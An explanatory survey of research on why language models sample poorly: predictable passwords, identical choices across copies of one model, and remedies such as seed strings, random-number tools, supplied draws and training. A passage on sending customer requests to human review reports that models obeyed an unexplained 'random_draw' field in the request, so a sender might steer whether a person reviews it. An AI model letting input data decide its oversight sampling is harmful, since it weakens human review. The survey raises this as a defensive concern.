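- Four said that hyphenated, timestamped identifiers would make Sol and Gemini send too many requests to review. Neither model sent any of the 48.
- Three more concerned the review task. Gemini did not select by identifier, Luna's rate was not clearly below 1%, and a second pattern in Sol's selections did not recur with new requests.
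- Five concerned changes to the group prompt, after which the models mostly relied on the identifier less than expected.
- Four concerned irrelevant text. Sol's choices had varied with the subject line of a Japanese prompt, but this carried over to other languages and wordings less than expected.

The researchers also forecast that Sol and Gemini agents numbered 1 to 4 would nearly all take part, because these numbers are tiny on a 128-bit scale. Instead, Sol's four agents took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups.

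The central predictions held. The researchers used the behaviour of single agents to predict a loss of 0.197 for Sol's groups with a shared identifier and 0.376 for those with timestamps. The actual losses were 0.211 and 0.385. The shared-identifier result therefore seems solid for these models and prompts, but the failures show that a rule found in one setting may not apply in another. Each study was a single run, mostly with one wording, and all the groups had four members.

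Using several companies' models may not solve the problem either. Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models.

### Copies that pick the same thing

Copies of a model also make matching choices when they have no identifier to work from. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded for matching another participant or for differing from one. Each model answered each question 50 times in separate calls. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

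| Pair | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models understood the task, and when they had to differ, most of their reasoning was about choosing something obscure. But a copy that reasons the same way is likely to find the same obscure answer. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy reduced the matches by only about 2 percentage points. Matches between copies fell to 12% when the models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. People still differed more often than models did at the highest temperature the models allowed.

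These models date from 2025 or earlier, but Foster found similar agreement in newer ones. In the matching pennies game from the last section, two copies in the role of Row should agree half the time. When the six models reasoned before answering, two calls with the same prompt agreed at least 90% of the time in 17 of 18 cases. Measuring agreement shows predictability that was not visible in the overall shares when models chose the first option in the list.

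*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) reports the same weakness in a physics simulation where each model acts as a particle. When asked to choose at random between two equally good states, the models gave fixed answers or chose based on the states' labels.

Agents that should split up a task can get stuck for this reason. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. At a temperature of 0 they never finished, because after each collision both agents switched in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help. Random choice would only partly help, since two agents choosing evenly among eight balls still collide one time in eight. A prompt that made each agent work out a division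 of labour from its role and the scene worked better. Across the paper's tests of this kind, its success rate was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other.

More capable models may cope better. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves. In games that reward players for making different choices, several small open models came close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better. The researchers calculated payoffs from probabilities the models stated, so the test does not show whether the models could have made choices with those probabilities.

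### Competing for limited space

Matching choices can cause problems when agents share a limited resource, such as bandwidth or electricity. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If only one unit were available and three agents each requested it independently with probability 1/3, they would overload the resource 26% of the time.

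That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they were told to maximize their own payoff. With three agents and one unit, the equilibrium under the study's payoffs is for each agent to request it half the time, which overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. The smaller models' result is therefore unremarkable. The larger models' result looks worse, but Mori and Johnson did not fully control for other differences between the runs, such as the prompts.

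A better model can become a disadvantage once many competitors use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides, with the less crowded side winning each round. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

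This may be because a strong agent gains by choosing the side that the weaker agents tend to avoid, but when six strong agents do so together, that side becomes the crowded one. Private random numbers did not restore the advantage, because few of the agents' choices followed them. The experiment was a pilot with one pair of models, and the evidence that Pro anticipated the weaker agents' choices is less strong than the evidence that its copies tended to choose the same side.

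## Can prompts, settings or training make a model less predictable?

Prompts and training can bring a model's small choices, such as a coin flip or a move in a game, close to the requested odds. No published test shows that either makes a model write safe passwords, and raising the temperature hardly helps. If a remedy leaves the choice to the model, the frequencies may stay uneven, one answer may reveal the next, or an opponent who runs the same model may still guess well.

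### Temperature

Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, but Irregular's test was too small to show whether this made the most common password rarer. In its main test of Claude Opus 4.6, at a temperature of 0.7, 18 of 50 passwords were identical. Irregular then asked for ten more at 1.0, the highest setting Anthropic allowed, and two were that same password. If its share had stayed at 36%, it would still have appeared no more than twice in about a quarter of such tests. Five of the ten began with a capital G, about the same share as in the main test. At a temperature of 0, all ten passwords were the most common one from the main test.

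A small rise in temperature does little when one token is much more likely than the rest. If a character has a 95% chance at a temperature of 0.7 and one other character has the remaining 5%, the first still has about an 89% chance at 1.0. GPT-4o sometimes favoured its first choice by a million to one, and reducing that ratio to two to one would take a temperature of about 20.

Gu and colleagues could try higher temperatures than Irregular because they tested open models from the Qwen3 family. They used temperatures from 0 to 2, and then 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The answers moved closer to the requested distribution as the temperature rose, but never passed the goodness-of-fit tests. The highest p-value for a bell curve was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8. Above 2, the models often failed to put their answer in the requested format and gave more absurdly large numbers.

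The format breaks because a high temperature also raises the chances of useless tokens. The post-trained OLMo3-7B in the earlier table gave the digit 3 a 69% chance. At a temperature of 10, 3 would make up only about 15% of the digits drawn, not far from the ideal 10%. But if the model's list also contained 100,000 other tokens, each with a one-in-a-billion chance at a temperature of 1, their combined chance would rise from 0.01% to more than 99.9% at a temperature of 10, and the answer would almost never be a digit.

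Software can prevent this by discarding the least likely tokens before picking one, but that also limits variety. Qwen3's recommended settings keep at most 20 candidates for each token, which would cap a 16-character password at about 69 bits of entropy if each token were one character. Gu and colleagues tried looser and tighter cut-offs without changing the temperature, and the models still failed every test.

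### Reasoning, wording and earlier answers

Switching a model's reasoning on or off does not remove the bias, as the earlier tests by Gu and colleagues and by Foster showed. The length of the reasoning does not matter much either. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, which they raised from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, making 100 separate calls at each step. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to reason at greater length, up to 500 words, reduced its errors slightly. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 72B did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

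The prompt's wording had a larger effect, but the effect differed by model. When the prompt gave only the probability of 1, Llama's share of 1s was off by 25 percentage points on average. One of the prompts that gave the probabilities of both 0 and 1 cut this to 12 points. But DeepSeek-V3 did best with only the probability of 1, and Qwen2.5 with only the probability of 0. A developer would have to test wordings on each model to find the best one, and even the best wordings left large errors.

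A model can also even out its answers if it sees the earlier ones, but this creates new patterns. When Gu and colleagues listed all the previous answers in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's digits came out nearly even, although it still failed to produce correct bell curves. It also tended to move away from the value it had just given, and traces of this lasted for about ten answers. This helps an opponent little, because ruling out one digit in ten only raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 11%. When the prompt showed only the last answer, the model mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2, which is much easier to exploit.

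Gu and colleagues also asked for 1,024 values in one reply. The models often wrote the wrong number of values. Some sets contained each digit about equally often, but one sequence repeated every ten values, so an opponent who had seen the first ten could predict most of the others. The first value of each reply was still biased, and when the models sampled from bell curves it always fell in a narrow range, so asking for a long reply does not help someone who needs only one value.

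Showing the model its earlier answers is also slow, because each call has to wait for the one before it. In a game, the opponent usually knows the earlier moves too.

### Writing a random-looking string first

A more promising approach is to make the model produce some randomness before it chooses. *String Seed of Thought*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, has the model write a random-looking string, compute a choice from that string, and then give the answer.

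In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the model can add up the standard numerical codes of the characters, divide by 3 and use the remainder to pick a move. The characters 7, b and Q have the codes 55, 98 and 81, which add up to 234. Dividing 234 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, so the model would play rock if 0 stands for rock. The prompt lets the model choose the formula. The models mostly used this one when the options had equal odds. When the odds were unequal, they often used a more complex formula that also depends on the order of the characters.

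This helps because a preference for rock or for the first option has little influence on the string. Small biases in the characters also tend to cancel out when the model adds up many characters.

The researchers tested five models, making 100 separate calls for each task and repeating this ten times. The table shows results for two tasks with unequal odds. One was a coin that should land on one side 70% of the time, and the other was a choice among nine options, one with a 36% chance and the others with 8% each. The errors are total variation distances, in percentage points.

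| Source | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, string first | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| Pseudorandom generator | 4.0 | | 12.8 | |

An error of 30 on the coin, or 64 on the nine options, means the model always chose the most likely answer. The generator also has some error because 100 draws rarely match the odds exactly. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning, did about as well as the generator when they wrote a string first.

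The researchers also compared the method with other prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and between 2 and 64 options. The closest in performance was a set of 50 rewordings of the request, with the options in a different order each time. That worked well for equal odds but less well for unequal ones. It also needs a program to pick the wording and the order, so some of the randomness comes from outside the model.

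In the rock-paper-scissors matches, the model played ten strong programs from a public collection. Each match had 100 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, so a perfectly random player would average zero. The programs could see both players' earlier moves, but the model saw none. The string method kept the model's average score near zero. A model that was only told to play the equilibrium did worse, and one that chose freely lost consistently.

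The model saw no earlier moves, so every round was in effect a new call with the same prompt. The programs had no sequence to learn and could only exploit unevenness in the move frequencies, most of which the string method had removed. Even an opponent with the same model could do little better than guess, provided it could not see the string or predict the token sampling. So when each choice has few options and is made in a separate call, even frequencies are enough to make it hard to predict.

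The method has clear limits, however:

- Short strings do not contain enough randomness, and long ones lead to arithmetic mistakes. With DeepSeek-R1 and nine options, the error was 45 points for 8 characters, 14 for 24 characters and 26 for 128 characters.
- Small models often cannot do the arithmetic. The method made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B worse at flipping a fair coin.
- Some models take shortcuts. QwQ-32B also got worse at the fair coin, and 947 of 1,000 strings that the researchers examined began with a 7. In 50 replies, the model used only the first character to decide. In 45 of those the character was a 7, and 43 of the 45 came out as tails.

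*String Seed of Thought* also reports that longer reasoning produces more complex strings, even at a temperature of 0, and calls these strings high-entropy. That term is misleading for security, because anyone who sends the same prompt to the same model at a temperature of 0 should get nearly the same strings, however complex they look.

### Comparing two strings

The method depends on the string, and models write some strings more often than others. If a model wrote the same string 36% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with passwords, and always converted it to a move with the same formula, those replies would all give the same move. Even if the other replies were spread evenly over rock, paper and scissors, that move would come up 57% of the time. Numerical seeds have the same weakness. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose a seed and then work through a pseudorandom algorithm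 by hand, the models chose certain seeds more often than others.

All six models failed the test of 16-character strings in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*. The paper proposes that the model write two such strings instead of one, shuffle each, and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher numerical code and 0 otherwise. It then reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 65,536 to get a value between 0 and 1, which it converts into a sample from the distribution it needs.

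Comparing the strings removes much of the bias because both come from the same source. If the model likes a certain character, the character is as likely to appear in one string as in the other. For independent characters, the chance of a 1 is

(1 − γ)/2,

where γ is the chance that the two characters are the same. A model that used only 29 characters, all equally often, would write a 1 about 48% of the time instead of 50%.

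The next table shows how evenly five models spread decimals between 0 and 1. Each figure is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the actual and expected running totals, averaged over five sets of 200 calls. A perfect source would average about 6, and a gap above 9.6 fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7 | 24.1 | 14.1 |
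| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2 | 37.3 | 8.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 30.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.2 | 16.2 | 8.9 |

Across these models and five distributions, two strings gave the smallest gap in 24 of 25 cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single string, because *String Seed of Thought* was designed for choosing among a few options and worked best with about 24 characters.

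Two strings from one reply are not really independent, since the model can see the first while it writes the second. To measure how much this matters, the researchers did the arithmetic with a program and changed only the source of the strings. Claude's gap was 34 points without shuffling, 14 with the model's own shuffling, and 5.5 with strings from a random generator. The generator's strings worked best for every model, so most of the remaining error comes from the strings.

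Arithmetic mistakes did surprisingly little harm. MiniMax-M2.5 compared the two strings correctly in only 6% to 24% of calls, yet its final values fitted most of the distributions about as well as they would have with correct arithmetic. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B's errors happened to cancel part of its bias. A good fit therefore does not show that a model followed the procedure.

The method also worked on a practical task. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer at C 64% of the time. With one string this fell to 38%. A simplified version with two strings put 24% to 26% of the correct answers at each of the four positions. It was less successful with coat colours in image descriptions, where brown came up 5% of the time instead of 14%. The method also uses many more tokens per answer than a direct request, so it is slower and more expensive.

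### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, to language models. An ordinary program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The prompt gives the model the proposal and the odds that the final answers should have, and the model accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, the program makes a new random proposal.

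If 1 should come up 30% of the time, the model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 three times in seven. Out of 1,000 flips, it would accept about 500 zeros and 214 ones, so ones would make up 30% of the 714 accepted flips.

This method reduced Llama's average error from 20 percentage points to 6. A perfectly random source would have an error of about 3 percentage points with 100 answers per step. For the other three models, the error fell by more than half in most cases.

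Much of the improvement comes from the program's coin. When the model is asked to simulate a fair coin, it should accept every proposal, so it adds no randomness of its own. When the program always proposed a 1, so the model had to supply all the randomness, Llama's error was 12 points. When the prompt also told the model how to calculate the right acceptance rate, the error rose to 18, almost as high as for a direct request.

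The coin would not fix a model that always takes the more likely option, as most models in Foster's 2026 study did. For a target of 30%, the model should accept only three in seven 1s, so it would reject them all. For a target of 40%, it should accept two in three, so it would accept them all, and half of its answers would be 1s. Its average error over all targets would fall from 25 points to 14, which is still poor. Xiao and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

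### Training for the right odds

In all 15 usable pairs of models that Ansari compared, the tuned model chose less evenly than the untuned one, but training can also have the opposite effect. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested two kinds of extra training on 12 models. The first gives the model the correct probability for each next token. For a number from 1 to 30, these are the fractions described earlier. The second draws many answers from the target distribution and trains the model on them in the usual way. Both substantially improved the models' sampling, including on types of distribution left out of the training.

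Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The difficulty is that a single coin flip is neither right nor wrong. Giving a whole group of answers one score for how well it matches the odds does not work either. The algorithm they used subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which leaves every answer with zero. They therefore scored each answer separately as

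2 × (target share − share among the other answers in the group).

If heads should come up 30% of the time but makes up 70% of the other answers, an answer of heads scores −0.8 and an answer of tails scores +0.8. The model gradually learns to give more of whichever answer comes up too rarely.

Training greatly reduced the error, but a lot remained. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a 68% chance before training and 4% afterwards, which is eight times the target. On 100 target distributions of types not covered in training, the median total variation distance was still 0.38 after subtracting the error expected from chance alone.

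The training took one to three hours on a single graphics processor and largely preserved the model's other abilities. Training directly on the correct probabilities could also match the targets, but it made the model worse at other tasks. The best remedy without training removed only 19% of the error. That is much less than *String Seed of Thought* reports, probably because a model this small cannot do the arithmetic that such prompts require.

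Gu and colleagues think it is unclear whether developers could include this kind of training in a general-purpose model. It might make the model worse at other tasks, or later training might undo its effects.

### Matching a distribution and keeping a secret

A choice among three moves needs far less randomness than a password. *String Seed of Thought* uses a standard result, the leftover hash lemma, to estimate how much a string must contain. If a string has min-entropy H and the model turns it into one of M options, the total variation distance from an even choice is at most

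½ × √(M × 2^(−H)).

The lemma assumes that the model picks its formula at random from a suitable family, independently of the string. Choosing among rock, paper and scissors with an error of at most one percentage point requires a string with about 13 bits of min-entropy. Producing one of the 2^98 possible 16-character passwords with the same error requires about 109 bits.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that its strings contain enough randomness for games, but nothing suggests that any model's strings come close to 109 bits. A formula cannot add the missing randomness, because an opponent who knows the likely strings and formulas can do the same calculation. If one string comes up 36% of the time and always leads to the same password, that password will come up at least 36% of the time too. The method with two strings is even more limited, because its 16 comparisons have at most 65,536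 different results. A password computed from them would have at most 16 bits of entropy, less than the 20 bits Irregular estimated for a password that GPT-5.2 wrote directly.

Passwords are also much harder to test than coin flips. A few hundred calls can show whether a model's coin flips are roughly fair, but no practical number of calls can show that it chooses evenly among 2^98 passwords. That would require examining the model's probabilities, which many services do not disclose.

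In principle, training could make model-written passwords strong. A model that gave 70 characters equal chances at every position would write 16-character passwords with 98 bits of entropy, as long as nobody could predict the token sampling. But errors at each position add up. The median total variation distance after the reinforcement learning was still 0.38. If every position had that error, with all the excess probability on one character, the password would have only about 21 bits of min-entropy.

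*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* warns against using its method for cryptographic keys, security tokens or anything with direct financial stakes, because an opponent who knows the prompt or has enough access to the system could predict the generated strings. Irregular concludes that neither prompting nor changing the temperature can fix the weakness of model-written passwords.

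## Does handing the job to a random generator solve the problem?

Handing the draw to a random generator removes the model's favourites, but only if the model uses the generator and the generator has a good seed. Passwords and keys also have to stay secret afterwards. Developers can set this up in three ways, which leave different amounts to the model:

- Tool call: the model may ask a generator for a number, and decides whether to ask and what to do with the answer.
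- Supplied draw: a program puts a random number into the prompt, and the model turns it into a choice.
- Choice in code: an ordinary program draws the number and makes the choice, so the model has no part in it.

### A generator that repeats itself

Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and told them they could use it to pick a random digit. In every run the models wrote much the same Python program, which called Python's ordinary random number generator. The program looked correct, but the sandbox kept returning the same values.

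The models' code typically set no seed, which is normally harmless because Python then takes a fresh one from the operating system. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox fixed the seed. The sandbox also kept nothing from one call to the next, so every call would have restarted the same sequence. A user who saw only one answer could not have noticed.

Most of the problem went away when the prompt also told the models to set a fresh seed each time, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction and sampled correctly, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes ignored it. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers too often, probably because they read the same time from the clock. Letting the model pick the seed does not help, because models choose some seeds more often than others, just as they do with numbers.

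A model that can't run code can work through a generator's algorithm by hand if the prompt contains the code and a seed. For digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B matched the real program 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21.3% of the time. The models struggled with bell curves, which need two random numbers in a row, because by the second number the generator's internal value was too large for them to multiply correctly. Each call also needs its own seed, and Gu and colleagues suggest numbering the calls and adding a constant. Such seeds work for statistics, but anybody could guess them.

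Working by hand is also slow and expensive. Gu and colleagues think a generator that remembers its position between calls would be more practical, though they did not test one. Each call would continue the sequence, so the model would never have to deal with seeds.

### Why the clock is fine for simulations and unsafe for secrets

The current time is usually a good enough seed for a simulation, where seeds only need to differ from run to run because nobody is trying to guess the numbers. A password needs a seed that an attacker cannot work out, and an attacker can often narrow down the time, for example from the date on an account or a file.

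Suppose a program seeds its random generator from a clock that counts microseconds, and an attacker knows the hour in which the program created a password. An hour has 3.6 billion microseconds, so the program could have produced at most 3.6 billion passwords, or about 32 bits. If the attacker knows the minute, the limit is 60 million, or about 26 bits. A longer password would not change either limit. So a password from a clock-seeded generator can be about as weak as one that Claude Opus 4.6 composed, which Irregular put at 27 bits.

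On its Android Developers site, Google gives a similar warning about hard-coded seeds, even for secure generators. It recommends a secure generator wherever security matters and an ordinary one for everything else.

The ordinary generator the Gemini models chose was therefore fine for picking a digit but would have been wrong for a password. It is unclear how often models make that mistake with real secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched ChatGPT conversations with text-matching rules and found 17 cases of weak random generation in 3,032 conversations whose code used random numbers. That is about 0.6%, but much of the code probably had nothing to do with secrets, so the share among passwords and keys could be much higher.

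People made this mistake long before language models did. An entry in GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a weak random function in older versions of CryptoJS, a JavaScript cryptography library. A program that requested 128 random bits got one of only about 2^39 possible values, and one that requested 256 bits got one of about 2^47. Ordinary computers can try all of them. Some cryptocurrency wallets used this function to create recovery phrases, the lists of words that give access to a user's money, and those phrases would have looked random.

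### When the model decides whether to draw

In the matching pennies study described earlier, Foster also ran every task with a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The models could request up to four numbers per decision and could ignore them. Foster did not tell them in the prompt to randomize or how to turn a number into a choice.

When the prompt stated the probability, all six models drew a random number in more than 99% of decisions, and four did so every time. They usually chose the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. At unequal odds, Haiku, Luna and Gemini together chose the less likely letter 525 times with the generator, close to the roughly 500 expected, and 6 times without it.

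In the game, the models did not always use the tool. The table shows both results. "Error" is the average gap, in percentage points, between a letter's stated probability and how often the model chose it. The drawing column covers the games in which the large prize was four or eight times the base prize, and the opponent's gain is averaged over all games.

| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Drew a number in the game | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
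|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The errors with the tool are about as small as perfectly random choices would produce. Those would show an error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, for which Foster collected more replies.

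The game was harder because the models first had to decide to choose at random. When the large prize was only twice the base prize, all six drew a random number in at least 96% of decisions. When it was larger, Gemma 4 hardly ever drew one, and as Row it still played Top at least 96% of the time. Gemini drew one in every decision when the large prize was smallest and in 38% when it was largest. The models probably drew less often because they had found an argument for one particular move and so had no reason to choose at random.

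Drawing a random number was not always enough either. Nemotron drew one in 94% of these decisions, but as the Column player it chose Left 31% of the time when the equilibrium share was 12.5%. The random number was good, but Nemotron probably applied the wrong probability to it.

As a result, an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. For Haiku and Luna, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Luna's figure (3.7%) is almost identical to Qwen's (3.9%), which is distinguishable from zero only because it rests on four times as many replies, so this doesn't show that Luna played better. Foster also estimated what an opponent who knew a model's exact habits could earn, and the data cannot rule out gains of up to 14% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

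When copies of a model used the tool, they also made the same move less often. With the larger prizes, two copies of Haiku, Luna or Nemotron playing Row matched about half the time, as they should. Two copies of Gemma still matched at least 93% of the time.

Mentioning a random-number tool may have suggested to the models that they should randomize, and Foster notes that the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the numbers themselves. Foster advises developers to state the probabilities and supply the generator if they know the right probabilities. If the model has to work them out, developers can check how often it makes each choice before relying on it, although this will not correct a bias.

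### When the model receives a number

Putting a random number into the prompt leaves the model with an ordinary calculation. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt gave the number 0.639… and asked for one of seven colours with equal odds. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.48, dropped the fraction and took colour number 4, counting from zero. To draw from a bell curve, the model has to find the point where the share of the curve below it equals the random number. For 0.025, that point is about 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

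Whether a model converts supplied numbers correctly depends on its size. The table shows p-values for six Qwen3 models on this task, and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Digit from 0 to 9 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 | 0.23 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four largest models have exactly the same p-value for digits, 0.23, most likely because they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. If so, the p-value describes the supplied numbers, and the models added no error. When asked for a digit without a supplied number, the 32-billion-parameter model had a p-value of about 10⁻²³⁵. Larger models also handled choices among four directions with unequal odds and a mixture of two bell curves, though Gu and colleagues expect failures as the conversion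 becomes more complicated.

The choice is then exactly as unpredictable as the number. The two supplied numbers that Gu and colleagues print are the first two that Python's ordinary generator produces with seed 42. Researchers normally fix the seed so that others can repeat the experiment, but an opponent who knew the seed could work out every choice in advance.

Ezaki and colleagues gave models a random draw when asking them to send 1% or 0.5% of customer requests to a human reviewer. The draw appeared in each request as a field called "random_draw", with no explanation of its purpose. Half the draws were below the target and half above. Without the draw, the four models had either chosen requests by their identifiers or chosen almost none. They followed the draw in 383 of 384 answers, even when the identifier would otherwise have triggered a review. The result was the same when the field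 was renamed "nonce", a cryptographic term for a number used only once. In all 768 answers in the group task, agents with a private random number took part if it was below one third and stayed out otherwise.

A further test used ordinary random draws for 1,008 requests, and only six draws fell below 1%. All four models sent those six requests to review. Six cases are not many, since a model that acted on only 60% of low draws would still get all six right about 5% of the time. The earlier test adds evidence because it gave each model about 48 low draws. Low draws were unusually common in that test, but a model that sees one request at a time cannot tell.

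Wrongly sending requests to review may matter more when the target review rate is small. Gemini sent four requests to review that it should have approved, and Claude sent one. If Gemini's error rate of four in about 1,000 persisted, it would raise a 1% review rate to 1.4%. Ezaki and colleagues say that reliable selection of rare events in real use is still unproven.

They advise developers to draw a new number for each decision in trusted code, where the people who send the requests can neither predict nor influence it. This matters because the models followed a number in the request without being told to, so a sender who could write to that field might be able to decide whether a person reviews the request. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether a sender could do this. Each agent also needs its own number if the agents' choices are to be independent. A shared number would probably make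 groups unanimous again, as a shared identifier did. A shared number is useful when the choices should agree. For example, software that follows one request through several programs can use a common random number so that all of them record the same requests.

### Leaving the model out of the choice

If ordinary code makes the choice, the model cannot decline to draw, misread the number or use the wrong threshold. A few lines of code can draw a random number and send the request to review when the number is below 0.01. Ezaki and colleagues mention this option and a variant for cases where the same request should always get the same decision. The variant bases the decision on the request's identifier mixed with a secret salt, so that outsiders cannot compute which requests will be selected. They tested neither, but the plain version hardly needs testing with language models because no model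 is involved in the choice.

A random generator works best when somebody already knows the right odds, as with a 1% audit. In a game, someone has to work them out first. Models are much better at stating probabilities than at sampling from them, so the model could output the probabilities and a program could draw the move. Foster did not try this, and a model might still assign 100% to the move it picks most often.

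*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* calls outside code the dominant strategy for random draws but objects to relying on it, arguing that a model that needs a script for the simplest draw "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". That is a fair criticism of models' understanding, but it doesn't weaken the case for outside code when someone just needs a random choice, unless the model has no access to code.

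### Passwords and keys

The published advice is not to have the model generate secrets at all. GitGuardian says a password manager, a vault or similar software should generate all passwords. A vault is a program that stores secrets and releases them only to authorised people and software. Irregular recommends password managers for people and the operating system's secure generator for programs and agents. These tools handle the seed, which the Gemini models in the sandbox did not do by default.

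A password generator also has to convert random bits into characters, and this step is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose a program takes a random byte, which has 256 possible values, divides it by 70 and uses the remainder to pick one of 70 characters. Because 256 is 3 × 70 + 46, the first 46 characters each come up for four byte values and the other 24 for three. The most likely characters then have a 1 in 64 chance instead of 1 in 70, and a 16-character password has 96 bits of min-entropy instead of 98. This mistake is harmless, but it shows why Irregular warns that building a password generator takes care.

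Irregular says that a written instruction telling a coding agent to use a secure generator is useful, but should come second to technical controls that block or override passwords the agent composes. This is probably because, in its own tests, changing "generate" to "suggest" was enough to make some agents compose a password themselves. A control that checks the password doesn't depend on how the developer worded the request. Irregular also wants AI companies to train their models to prefer secure generation, which would help the many users who never write such instructions.

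One such control is a scanner that looks for secrets in what an agent reads, writes and runs. GitGuardian recommends its own. A scanner alone would probably miss some model-written passwords, because they have no fixed format. A stricter rule is to reject any password that appears directly in code or a settings file, whoever wrote it.

Better tools don't fix passwords that already exist. Irregular therefore advises security teams to find and replace passwords that models or agents may have written, especially in organisations where AI works on both the code and the running systems. Teams can rarely tell who wrote a password from the string alone, so they will often have to rely on when and how somebody set up the system.

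A strong password can also leak. GitGuardian points out that a password from a chat has crossed the network, is known to the AI provider and may remain in a log file on the user's computer. The same risk exists when an agent correctly runs a secure generator and the password appears in the output, because the model reads that output as part of the conversation. Anyone who can open the transcript can copy the password, even if it has 98 bits of entropy. A safer method is for a program to put the new password straight into a vault and give the agent only its name in the vault. The agent can then write code that uses the name to fetch the password when the code runs.

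### What official guidance requires

Official guidance on random generators relies on components that specialists have designed and tested. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions*, published on September 25, 2025, completed a three-part series. According to NIST, the first part specifies the algorithms that stretch a seed into a long sequence, and the second covers the sources of unpredictability that supply the seed. The new part describes how to combine them into a complete generator. Most programmers never need to build one, because they can use the generator in their operating system.

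NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a 2020 version, sets the current US rules for passwords. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection on an account, and at least 8 if it is used with a second check, such as a code on a phone. Websites should set any maximum length at 64 characters or more. They must also allow password managers and automatic filling, which make a long random password no harder to use than a short one. Someone whose password manager creates and fills in every password has little reason to ask a chatbot for one.

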